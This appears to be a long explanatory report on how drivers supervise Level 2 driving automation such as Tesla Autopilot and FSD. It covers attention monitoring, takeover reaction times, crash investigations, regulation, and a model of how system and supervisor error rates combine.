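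The car starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road and gives an alert if the driver doesn't look back in time. A longer limit is less likely to annoy drivers by interrupting a mirror check before a lane change, but it misses more lapses and lets the car travel further with nobody watching. Timing each glance separately can miss a driver who often looks away briefly, so a system may also add up the time spent looking away over a longer period.

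The alerts start gently and then escalate, because a sudden loud alarm can startle a driver into swerving or braking hard. The table shows the sequence that Mueller and colleagues recorded in their Teslas, which used the torque sensor. Autopilot sometimes skipped the early stages.

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, flashing blue light, request to turn the wheel slightly | None | Continues normally |
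| 2 | Small red hands, faster flashing, same request | One short tone | Continues normally |
| 3 | Small red hands, flashing that speeds up further, same request | Two short tones | Continues normally |
| 4 | Large red hands, message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

A driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a warning on the screen, so the later stages add sound, and some other cars vibrate the seat or the wheel. During the slowdown, most systems keep the car in its lane, and some make an emergency call. In most cars, the driver can end the sequence at any point by taking control.

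Stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous, so it comes last. A lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention, and Mueller and colleagues cite survey research in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts far more unpleasant. But the driver who triggers a lockout may have been falling asleep, and must then drive manually or pull over.

### What the monitor can't measure

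In the earlier example from the Chinese fleet, a sanitation worker steps into the path of a car whose planned trajectory leaves too little room. Suppose two drivers are both looking at the worker. One is about to brake because the car isn't moving over, while the other assumes the car will steer around the worker, or is thinking about their job. A camera would record the same gaze for both, and neither would receive an alert.

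Software can only infer attention from behaviour. It can detect that a driver is awake, facing forward and holding the wheel, which covers much of what ISO calls availability and some of what it calls engagement. But a picture of the face gives little evidence of whether the driver understands the situation and intends to step in, and some drivers crash while looking directly at the hazard.

The system can also misjudge an attentive driver. Someone who looks at the centre screen may be choosing music or checking the car's planned path before a lane change. A Model 3 shows both on the same touchscreen, along with the speed, the map and the attention reminders, so the driver's gaze zone doesn't show which of these they are looking at.

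Measuring hands has the same weakness. Fortune (2022) reported on an investigation by the US regulator NHTSA into Teslas that had struck stationary emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. In the crashes with video, the drivers should have been able to see the vehicles for an average of 8 seconds before impact. That was plenty of time to brake, so slow reflexes don't explain the crashes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune that a person can easily have a hand on the wheel and be "completely disengaged from driving".

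### Predicting how the driver will respond

Researchers have tried to go beyond tracking gaze and predict whether a driver would take over, and how well. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) does this with a neural network that uses data from the 10 seconds before a possible takeover. Its inputs include the driver's gaze, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance; the car's speed and position; the task the driver is doing; and answers to questionnaires about stress and workload.

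The network predicts whether the driver will take over, how quickly, and how well. It was correct 96% of the time about whether the driver would take over. It was 93% accurate at placing the takeover time in one of three bands (under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, or longer), but only 77% accurate when the researchers used five bands. It was 83% accurate at classifying the takeover as good, medium or poor. A good takeover moved the car about one lane to the side to avoid an obstacle, a medium one moved it further than necessary, and a poor one left it in the blocked lane.

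Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, drivers took over in about 85% of the silent failures, so a program that always predicted a takeover would have been about 85% accurate without measuring anything. If 10 of 100 drivers won't respond, a system with 96% accuracy could make all four of its mistakes on those ten and miss 40% of the drivers it is most important to find. DeepTake did adjust for uneven groups during training, and it reported a second score that combines false alarms and misses, which was 0.93 out of 1 for predicting whether the driver would take over.

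The data are also more limited than the paper's count of about 2 million observations suggests. These are rapid readings from 765 events, 45 for each of 17 people. The participants were all aged 18 to 30 and sat at a simple simulator with a 30-inch monitor, where they took over by pressing two buttons. Takeover requests, when given, came about 13 seconds before the hazard. Only nine of each person's 45 events were silent failures. The developers acknowledge that results on real roads could differ.

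DeepTake's purpose is to let drivers read or use a phone as long as the system predicts that they would respond in time. That could make sense at Level 3, where the car has to request a takeover. At Level 2, a prediction that someone would respond well to an alarm is little help when the system fails without sounding one. A Level 2 car could still alert the driver earlier when the predicted response is poor.

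Safe-SCAD (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving), a research project that includes DeepTake, connects predictions about the driver to a controller that decides when and how to give alerts. Because the controller depends on a neural network that can be wrong, the researchers also check the network with a mathematical tool called Marabou. For a given range of inputs, Marabou can prove, for instance, that a small change in the measured heart rate won't change the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, because the proof only shows that it is stable.

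*Driver-WM* (Chi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that forecasts the driver's movements. The researchers use video of both the cabin and the road because they reason that traffic affects what a driver does next. From about 1.5 seconds of video, the model predicts the positions of 136 points on the driver's body over the next 1.5 seconds.

The model's predictions were off by an average of 71 pixels in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. Assuming that the driver would stay still gave an error of only 53 pixels, because people in cars mostly stay still. The model did better than this assumption in the 10% of clips with the most movement, which matter more for safety. By the last predicted frame in those clips, its error was 156 pixels, compared with 179 for the assumption. However, a simpler version that predicted a single fixed pose had a slightly lower error than the model when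 averaged over all the frames in those clips.

The researchers also used the model's output to rank clips by how likely the driver was to move a lot. This ranking scored 0.18, against 0.14 for one based on predicted motion alone, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.10. That is a real improvement but far from a dependable warning. The study didn't test whether anyone was ready to take over. Predicting that a hand will move towards the wheel would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the driver was about to steer the right way.

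### Rules in Europe and the United States

UN Regulation 171 covers what it calls driver control assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn a driver who isn't. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must make the warnings more insistent and eventually stop the car. The manufacturer must not lead drivers to overestimate what the system can do.

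In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) under this regulation. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the assessment took 18 months and involved 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and more than 400 requirements. By mid-September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests.

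The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't check how RDW tested the driver monitoring. The distance driven is by itself little evidence of how well the monitoring works. If trained testers did most of the driving, their behaviour wouldn't show how customers act after a month, which is when habits had changed in several of the IIHS studies. Drivers in Europe have to pass the tutorial quiz before switching the system on, but passing shows only that they knew the rules that day.

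In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly acts after the cars are on the road. In an earlier investigation, the agency concluded that Autopilot took over much of the driving without doing enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in 2023 to improve driver engagement. According to Fortune, NHTSA also holds that a driver's misuse of a system doesn't rule out a defect in it. Otherwise, a manufacturer could answer every case of inattention by pointing to the owner's manual.

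IIHS can't order a recall, but it rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems. To do well, a system has to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and, if the driver doesn't respond, slow the car and lock the driver out of the system. Nearly all of the 14 systems it rated received its lowest rating, "poor", a result that Motor1's *IIHS* also mentions. The ratings assess the design of the safeguards, so a good rating wouldn't prove that drivers pay attention. After its Tesla study, IIHS concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards have to ensure the change makes them more attentive.

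### The videos of sleeping drivers

In September 2026, NBC News reported that it had identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois then wrote to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy. Krishnamoorthi asked for answers by 30 September, according to his office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

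In his letter, Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA knew of the videos and had discussed them with Tesla, and how many crashes since January 2024 had involved inattentive or drowsy drivers. He also asked how well the cabin camera works when it can't see the driver clearly, and what findings would lead the agency to declare a defect. Tesla, NHTSA and the transportation department didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Tesla maintains that both Autopilot and FSD require a fully attentive driver.

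The letter also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Tesla reportedly introduced with a 2025 software update. A driver who follows this suggestion turns on a system that needs an alert supervisor just after the car has detected that the driver is drowsy. The message has some justification, because a drowsy person who is steering may drift out of the lane, and FSD would probably prevent that. But advising the driver to stop and rest would avoid both problems.

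The videos are good evidence that people sometimes appear to sleep while the car keeps driving. A long clip can also show that the monitoring system failed to wake the driver or stop the car during that time, but a short clip can't, because an alert may have sounded just after the recording ended. Some people may have been pretending, or may have closed their eyes only briefly. Popa describes the same 43 videos as showing drivers asleep or otherwise distracted, so fewer than 43 may show a sleeping driver.

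The videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep with the system on, because nobody knows what share of these episodes someone films and posts and a journalist then finds. The 43 videos would represent 4,300 episodes if that share is one in 100, and 430,000 if it is one in 10,000. The share also changes over time. The videos from 2026 could reflect more sleeping, more Teslas with FSD, or more people looking out for sleeping drivers. Calculating a rate would also require the total distance driven with the system on.

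Police reports have similar gaps. Popa mentions 13 citations in California. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that in November the Ontario Provincial Police charged a Model Y driver in Ottawa with sleeping at the wheel. In September, a motorist in Colorado told police that both people in the front of a Tesla on Interstate 70 seemed to be asleep, but officers couldn't find the car.

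Successful warnings are even less likely to be recorded. Fedore (2026), in *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*, interviewed Eric Secrist, a Tesla driver from Wyoming who had dozed off with the system on. Secrist said that the car notices and "it does wake you up". Nobody outside the car would have had a reason to film that. Tesla could produce a much better estimate by randomly sampling trips and checking how often its cabin cameras detected closed eyes, how long the eyes stayed closed, and whether the alerts worked.

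## From noticing an error to controlling the car

A driver who is awake and watching the road still needs time to correct a system's error. The driver has to notice the hazard, realize that the car won't deal with it, move a hand or foot to the controls, and make a first input, such as pressing the brake pedal. That input may disengage the system, but the driver still has to bring the car to a safe speed and position. The driver may not have stable control until several seconds after the log records the disengagement.

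Drivers can get stuck at any of these stages or complete some of them early. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described not seeing an object in the road until their fiancé pointed it out. Another was waiting to turn right with FSD on and watching a woman who was waiting to cross. This driver expected the car to drive at her when the light changed and, by the driver's account, it did. Because the second driver had already noticed the hazard and prepared for the error, the physical movement of taking over was almost the only step left.

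### A stationary car at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) towards a stationary car that the system has not detected. The driver is looking ahead with one foot on the floor. The table shows how far the moving car travels during each stage.

| Stage | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver notices the stationary car | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| Driver understands that they must brake | 0.45 | 12.5 |
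| Foot moves to the brake pedal | 0.30 | 8.3 |
| First input; the system disengages and the brakes build up force | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| Car brakes to a stop | 3.97 | 55.1 |
| Total | 5.42 | 95.4 |

The times for understanding and for moving the foot come from research on manual driving summarised in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023). The times for noticing and for the brakes are assumptions, as is the firm braking rate of 7 metres per second squared. On a wet road, with braking at 4 metres per second squared, the total rises to 137 metres.

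The time assumed for understanding is probably too short for a supervised car. Someone driving manually knows that the car won't brake unless they press the pedal. A supervising driver has to judge whether the system will brake, and waiting often seems reasonable because it usually does. But if the driver in the table would have stopped just short of the stationary car, a driver who waits one second longer hits it at 71 km/h. A display of the planned path might shorten this hesitation.

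### Steering back from the wrong lane

Paula and colleagues measured some of these stages in a moving simulator. Thirty-two people aged 24 to 46 used a Level 2 system on a country road. After 8.7 kilometres, the system failed to turn sharply enough in a bend, and the car crossed into the oncoming lane as another car approached. The researchers had seen VW and Tesla systems do this in road tests, where the warning to take over appeared only after the car had crossed the line. In the simulator, the warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed.

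One driver was already steering manually. The other 31 ended up in the oncoming lane, and 29 of them had their hands on or between their knees when the car reached the line. On average, their hands began to move 0.37 seconds later. Reaching the wheel and starting to steer took another 0.44 seconds, and turning the wheel to its furthest angle took 0.65 more. At 100 km/h, a car would travel 41 metres in those 1.46 seconds. The drivers spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane.

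All 31 said they realised they had to act when the car was close to the line or crossing it, so the warning came too late to prompt them, and their measured reaction times start from an obvious error. A driver watching a car drift slowly towards the line has a harder decision, because the system might still correct itself.

The researchers want courts to use their results when judging whether a driver could have avoided a crash. They propose a steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, but they calculated this range from the uncertainty in the average times, which is smaller than the variation between drivers. If the three times varied independently and followed a bell curve, about a quarter of drivers like these would need longer than 1.74 seconds. A court that treated 1.74 seconds as the limit for a careful driver could blame many people who reacted normally.

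### Takeover times after a request

Many takeover experiments give drivers a warning and time their response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers in non-critical situations took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A few drivers took much longer than the rest, so Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the full distribution of times. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies to measure how takeover times depend on the time available, the driver's other activities, the urgency, and the form of the request.

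These times don't apply to silent failures. A takeover request alerts drivers that they have to act, which leaves them much less to do in the first two stages. In a silent failure, drivers have to realize this themselves, and some never do. Someone who never responds has no takeover time, so an average of the recorded times leaves out the worst cases.

The longest times after a request can be misleading in the opposite way. With no danger ahead, a driver may finish reading a message before taking the wheel, so a time of 25.7 seconds doesn't show how long that driver would need to respond to a stopped car.

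Experiments without a takeover request give a better idea of the delay. Paula and colleagues cite one in which drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving when the system failed to react to a braking vehicle ahead. At 100 km/h, the car travels an extra 28 to 42 metres in that time. In another, when a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane, drivers using a Level 2 system took 1.27 seconds on average to start correcting the steering, compared with 0.69 seconds for those who were already steering. But Paula and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it braked about as quickly as in manual driving.

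Silent failures also cause crashes on real roads. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes one such crash on an urban expressway in December 2022. It was 11 p.m., but the weather was clear and streetlights lit the road. A car using a Level 2 system approached a construction zone with cones, signs and engineering vehicles. The car gave no warning or takeover request. Emergency braking and steering began only near the zone, and the car hit one of the engineering vehicles. The paper attributes the crash partly to the driver's over-reliance on the system.

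### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what drivers do when a system that has worked almost perfectly misses an obstacle. The drivers supervised the car on a test track for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle, which then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road.

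Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. The participants rode in a Volvo XC90 on a track near Gothenburg, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The stationary car was an inflatable dummy, which drivers could first see from a crest 206 metres and about 11 seconds away. The vehicle ahead then hid the dummy again, and moved aside when about 60 metres remained.

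The test car drove at up to 70 km/h and neither braked nor warned the driver. At 70 km/h, the car needs 27 metres to stop under firm braking. After the vehicle ahead moved aside, the driver had 1.7 seconds to start braking and still stop in time, and longer than that to steer around the obstacle.

After the event, the participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. All 21 people who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and the other 25 in that group avoided the obstacle. None of the 26 people with low trust or the four in between crashed.

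The timing suggests that the high-trust drivers lost time between showing surprise and starting to steer. Both groups typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, well before the vehicle ahead moved aside. The low-trust drivers started steering 1.91 seconds before reaching it, while the high-trust drivers started at 1.10 seconds. These are medians, and they include the drivers who crashed. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

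These results also show that takeover time is hard to define when there is no takeover request. A driver who steered 1.91 seconds before the obstacle did so about 9 seconds after it first became visible, but only 0.6 seconds after it came fully into view. Either figure could count as the reaction time, depending on when the researcher thinks the driver should have understood the danger.

According to Pipkorn and colleagues, almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. A driver who expects this won't yet see an obstacle growing larger in the windscreen as a sign of failure, because it looks the same just before the car brakes by itself. The driver waits for the car to brake, and by the time it clearly won't, there may be no room left to avoid the obstacle.

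Participants rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. They also knew that they were in an experiment, and a garbage bag isn't very frightening. But drivers hit the dummy car about as often as the bag (8 of 30 compared with 13 of 46), so indifference to the bag doesn't explain the crashes.

Although these drivers looked at the obstacle, about 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Monitoring their gaze could have identified some of them before the obstacle appeared, but only by tracking it over more than the last few seconds.

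### Whether hands on the wheel help

Holding the wheel removes one stage of a steering takeover, and that stage took an average of 0.44 seconds in the experiment by Paula and colleagues. But holding the wheel had no clear benefit in the Gothenburg experiment, where nine of the 30 people who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. In a comparison of 30 drivers from each group, those who had to hold the wheel started steering slightly later, although the difference could easily be chance.

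The results probably differ because a different stage caused the delay in each experiment. In the bend, the drivers knew immediately that they had to steer, so moving their hands was a large part of the response. The drivers in Gothenburg had several seconds to get their hands ready, and many still didn't think they needed to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel may help more when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because a driver can counter-steer by reflex.

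Two other experiments also suggest that the delay occurs at the decision stage. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers made their first manoeuvre later with the automation on than when driving manually, and their time-to-collision was lower. There was little evidence that automation delayed their first look at the hazard, and the one significant difference may have been a false positive.

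In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested 96 people in a modified Infiniti with a safety driver. In one of the two surprise events, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow-moving one. Several drivers relied on the adaptive cruise control to slow the car instead of braking.

The researchers had trained some participants to expect more from the steering system than others did, but this did not affect how quickly they responded. After the surprise, however, participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, even though they rated their trust in the system about as highly as before. The study observed them only for the rest of a roughly four-hour session, so the change might not last.

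### Takeovers in ordinary driving

Wang and Zhou studied what happens on ordinary roads once drivers start to act. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The cars carried software based on openpilot, which either drove or only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove. The manufacturers' systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips. Each 20-second clip has the disengagement in the middle and combines road video with signals such as speed, steering, pedal use and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

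Many takeovers are the start of a planned manoeuvre, such as a turn or a stop at a red light. The researchers removed these and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or continued following another vehicle. When the team relabelled 325 clips without looking at the original labels, the new labels matched the originals in only 79% of cases.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver's input began before the disengagement. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 2 metres. This is largely because pressing the brake often switches the system off. In the other cases, the input began at or after disengagement, for instance because the driver had cancelled the system with a button. Investigators who want to know when a driver reacted therefore need the pedal and steering data as well as the time of disengagement.

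The danger often continued to grow after disengagement. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these cases, the smallest time-to-collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This doesn't mean that the takeovers made the situation worse. Time-to-collision is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*. Wang and Zhou show that it changes at the rate

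d(*s*/*c*)/d*t* = −1 + *sb*/*c*²

Here *b* is how much faster the driver's car is losing speed than the vehicle ahead. The time-to-collision keeps falling until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, even if the driver is already braking hard enough to avoid a crash.

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a vehicle travelling at constant speed and is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, the car stops closing with 15 metres to spare. The time-to-collision still falls for the first 1.1 seconds, to about 3.9 seconds, before it rises. Time-to-collision can therefore fall after disengagement even when the takeover is calm and successful.

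Most of the recorded cases were not close calls. Across all takeovers with a suitable measurement, the median minimum time-to-collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the disengagement to 8.7 seconds after it. In the 2,031 cases where the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, the researchers estimate that half the drivers needed more than 2.1 seconds to stop closing or return to the earlier time-to-collision, and that about a quarter had done neither within 5 seconds. These estimates could be wrong if cases where the sensors lost track of the vehicle ahead differed from the others.

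The researchers also reviewed 749 takeovers with unusually small safety margins, abrupt movements or strong responses. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. The time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after 40% of these rapid approaches, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. In 97 of the 323, the video showed a vehicle in the car's path that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or was recorded inconsistently. Such detection problems could explain why a system didn't slow down, but the recordings don't include the manufacturers' internal data, so they can't show what the driving system had detected.

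### Looming as a cue for braking

Looming is the way an obstacle seems to grow as a car approaches it. Wang and Zhou measure it as the closing speed divided by the gap:

*Λ* = *c*/*s*

Looming is the inverse of the time-to-collision, and the researchers set it to zero when the car isn't closing. In the example with a 40-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, looming is 0.25 per second. It doubles if the gap is half as long or the closing speed is twice as high.

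They then fitted a formula to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least 5 seconds after the takeover:

braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × *Λ*

Here *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, and the formula uses the gap and the looming from 0.34 seconds earlier. For a car at 100 km/h in the example, it gives about 4.2 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, with the same gap and closing speed, it gives 2.5. For drivers whose data the researchers had not used to fit the formula, the typical error in the gap over 5 seconds was 1.3 metres when the formula was given the actual movement of the vehicle ahead, and 1.8 metres when that movement had to be predicted.

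They also used the formula to compare the system's driving before a takeover with how a human might have driven. They simulated a human driver starting from the car's actual speed and gap one second earlier, and calculated how much looming there would be now. If the actual looming is greater, the difference is called excess looming. For example, a car 60 metres behind another and closing at 3 metres per second has a looming of 0.05. If the simulated human would have braked enough to be closing at only 2.4 metres per second, looming would be about 0.04 and the excess 0.01.

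Excess looming of 0.01 raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. This fits the idea that drivers take over when the system brakes later than they would. But excess looming is a poor predictor of takeovers. Given two moments, one of them just before a disengagement, a model would identify that one 75.6% of the time without using excess looming as an input and 76.5% of the time with it. Some excess was present in 79% of the intervals, so a warning that sounded whenever it appeared would sound most of the time.

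The simulated human is also based on people who had just taken over, often because the car was getting too close. They may have braked harder than they would in relaxed manual driving. If so, the formula makes the system's response look later than it would to an ordinary driver. The measure covers only tracked vehicles ahead, so it can't be calculated for an obstacle the sensors have missed.

ADAS-TO has no video of the driver, so it can't show when someone noticed a hazard or understood the need to act. It also contains only takeovers. The Gothenburg drivers who never touched a control before the crash would have no first input to measure, and some would be missing from a dataset like this.

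### How the steering passes to the driver

A car can hand over the steering in two main ways. With traded control, either the system or the driver steers, and control switches when the driver turns the wheel with enough force. With shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel which way the system is steering and push against it.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two in a simulator. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road, driving four times with each kind of control. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer. In every automated drive, the system behaved as if it had not detected a motorcyclist and would have hit the rider unless the driver intervened.

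In the traded version, the system gave up the steering when the driver's torque, or turning force, exceeded 0.2 newton metres. At the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a force of about 1 newton, roughly the weight of a 100-gram chocolate bar. This low threshold makes a takeover easy, but a resting hand could trigger one by accident. A high threshold prevents this, but the driver has to push harder, and the wheel may suddenly turn further than intended when the system lets go.

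Control also has to return to the system at some point. In the traded version, the system resumed steering once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. This could be dangerous if the driver steers around a motorcyclist and relaxes while still beside them, because the system may turn back towards someone it never detected. The system simulated by Paula and colleagues also switched itself back on once the car was in the middle of its lane and the driver was no longer steering or pressing the pedals. A driver may therefore believe the automation is still off after it has resumed.

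George and colleagues found that the more the driver and the system steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Participants commented that resistance from the wheel made them feel less in control, but they liked gentle guidance when it matched what they wanted to do. Shared control might therefore help a driver notice early that the system is about to steer wrongly, but it can also make the error harder to correct.

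The study provides little evidence about which method is safer after the system has driven well for months, because the researchers had warned participants that it might cause collisions, and it failed on every automated drive. The researchers deliberately used simple versions of both methods. They treat the results as preliminary because the participants were few and came from one university community.

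### When a takeover goes wrong

A takeover can also endanger people, for instance if the driver brakes hard with a truck close behind. The second test by Paula and colleagues involved phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't in its path. With a truck following it, the car began an emergency stop for a vehicle turning off the road. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

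Only 7 of the 32 drivers pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Another 7 pressed the brake, 9 put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and 9 didn't move their foot at all. Half the drivers had read instructions for overriding the braking, but they did no better than the others. The 7 who succeeded took 0.82 seconds on average to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. Some hesitated, and one switched back and forth between the pedals. Drivers have years of practice at braking in an emergency but almost none at accelerating.

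In a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, the driver pressed the accelerator. The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), describes a 2025 Tesla Model 3 travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car continued straight across and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing a woman inside. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

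According to the NTSB, the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100% before the crash. Pressing the accelerator doesn't disengage FSD, so the driver's claim that the car was in self-driving mode and Tesla's claim that the driver overrode it could both be true. The preliminary report doesn't give the time when the driver pressed the pedal.

ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) gives more detail from court records, whose allegations have not yet been tested in court. Investigators allege that the driver used the accelerator and rolled through a stop sign. The system was due to turn left, but the car sped up and the steering wheel turned right. Within six seconds, the accelerator was fully down. The car continued straight at 73 mph and left the ground before hitting the house.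 Nobody pressed the brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault.

The published details don't show how far the driver pressed the pedal at each moment of those six seconds, or whether the driver or the system turned the wheel. The planned left turn may have been at an earlier junction, because traffic had to turn right at the one the NTSB describes.

The pedal data also can't show why the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver told investigators that they had passed out. ABC7 Chicago reports that tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, although a person can faint without any of these. Investigators also found internet searches about FSD being "too timid", which might suggest impatience with the system but don't establish what happened that evening. The driver may also have meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal. The driver faces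 a manslaughter charge and had not entered a plea by 16 July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by then.

Nothing published so far shows that FSD was making an error when the driver overrode it. If the court records are right, the car would have turned had the driver not pressed the accelerator. A carmaker could design the system to ignore a fully pressed accelerator when the car is heading for a building, but the car would have to recognise the building correctly. The same design could also stop a driver from overriding phantom braking, in which the system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

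## How the reliability of system and supervisor combine

Some takeovers prevent a crash, some come too late, and a few cause harm. A supervised car's safety depends on how often each kind happens per kilometre, which depends on both the system and the person supervising it.

### The rate of harm

Suppose the system makes *f* dangerous errors per kilometre, meaning errors that will cause harm unless the supervisor corrects them. The supervisor fails to correct a share *m* of them in time, which is the miss probability. Over *K* kilometres, the system makes *fK* dangerous errors, and *fKm* of them cause harm. The supervisor also makes *u* unnecessary takeovers per kilometre, each with a chance *h* of causing harm, for instance because the driver behind can't stop. Those add another *uKh*. Dividing the total by *K* gives the rate of harm per kilometre:

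*H* = *f* × *m*(*f*) + *u* × *h*

The miss probability *m*(*f*) depends on the error rate because people watch a system differently when it rarely fails. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, make this dependence central to judging a test programme. They warn that a supervisor's job gets harder as the system matures. A company therefore can't assume that its operators will catch a later system's errors as well as they caught an early prototype's.

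The second term is often small. If a supervisor makes one unnecessary takeover every 100 km and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm (both invented numbers), unnecessary takeovers cause one harm per 10 million km. Without this term, the formula is *H* = *f* × *m*(*f*).

The probability *m* is at most 1, so *H* can't exceed *f*. A car with a sleeping supervisor is as dangerous as the system alone. If engineers make the system *k* times better, so that *f* falls to *f*/*k*, the rate of harm falls only if *m* grows by a factor of less than *k*. For example, halving the number of errors reduces harm only if the supervisor becomes less than twice as likely to miss each one.

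### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented, although 0.28 is also the share of drivers who crashed in the Gothenburg track experiment.

| System | Dangerous errors | Miss probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 per 1,000 km | 0.01 | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Intermediate | 1 per 10,000 km | 0.28 | 1 per 36,000 km |
| Mature | 1 per 100,000 km | 0.28 | 1 per 357,000 km |

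The mature system alone is 100 times better than the early one, but only 3.6 times better when both have a supervisor. The intermediate system alone is 10 times better than the early one, but with a supervisor it is 2.8 times worse than the early system with a supervisor.

Even if the supervisor missed every error, the mature pair would do no worse than the early pair, because the mature system makes one dangerous error per 100,000 km, which is how often the early pair causes harm. A miss probability of 0.01 can grow at most 100-fold, so a more reliable system can increase harm only if its improvement is less than 100-fold. If supervisors already miss 28% of errors, the limit is 3.6-fold. The risk of increasing harm is therefore greater with an alert test crew than with inattentive customers, whose miss probability has less room to rise.

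*H* can also fall while the pair remains less safe than an ordinary driver. If people driving manually caused harm once per 200,000 km, again an invented number, only the mature pair in the table would be safer.

### Errors that are hard for both

The miss probability also depends on which errors the system makes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that a person and an AI system fail together only when both miss the same hazard. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the hazards. But if the assistant missed everything that the researcher missed, the figure would be 20%, the same as for the researcher alone.

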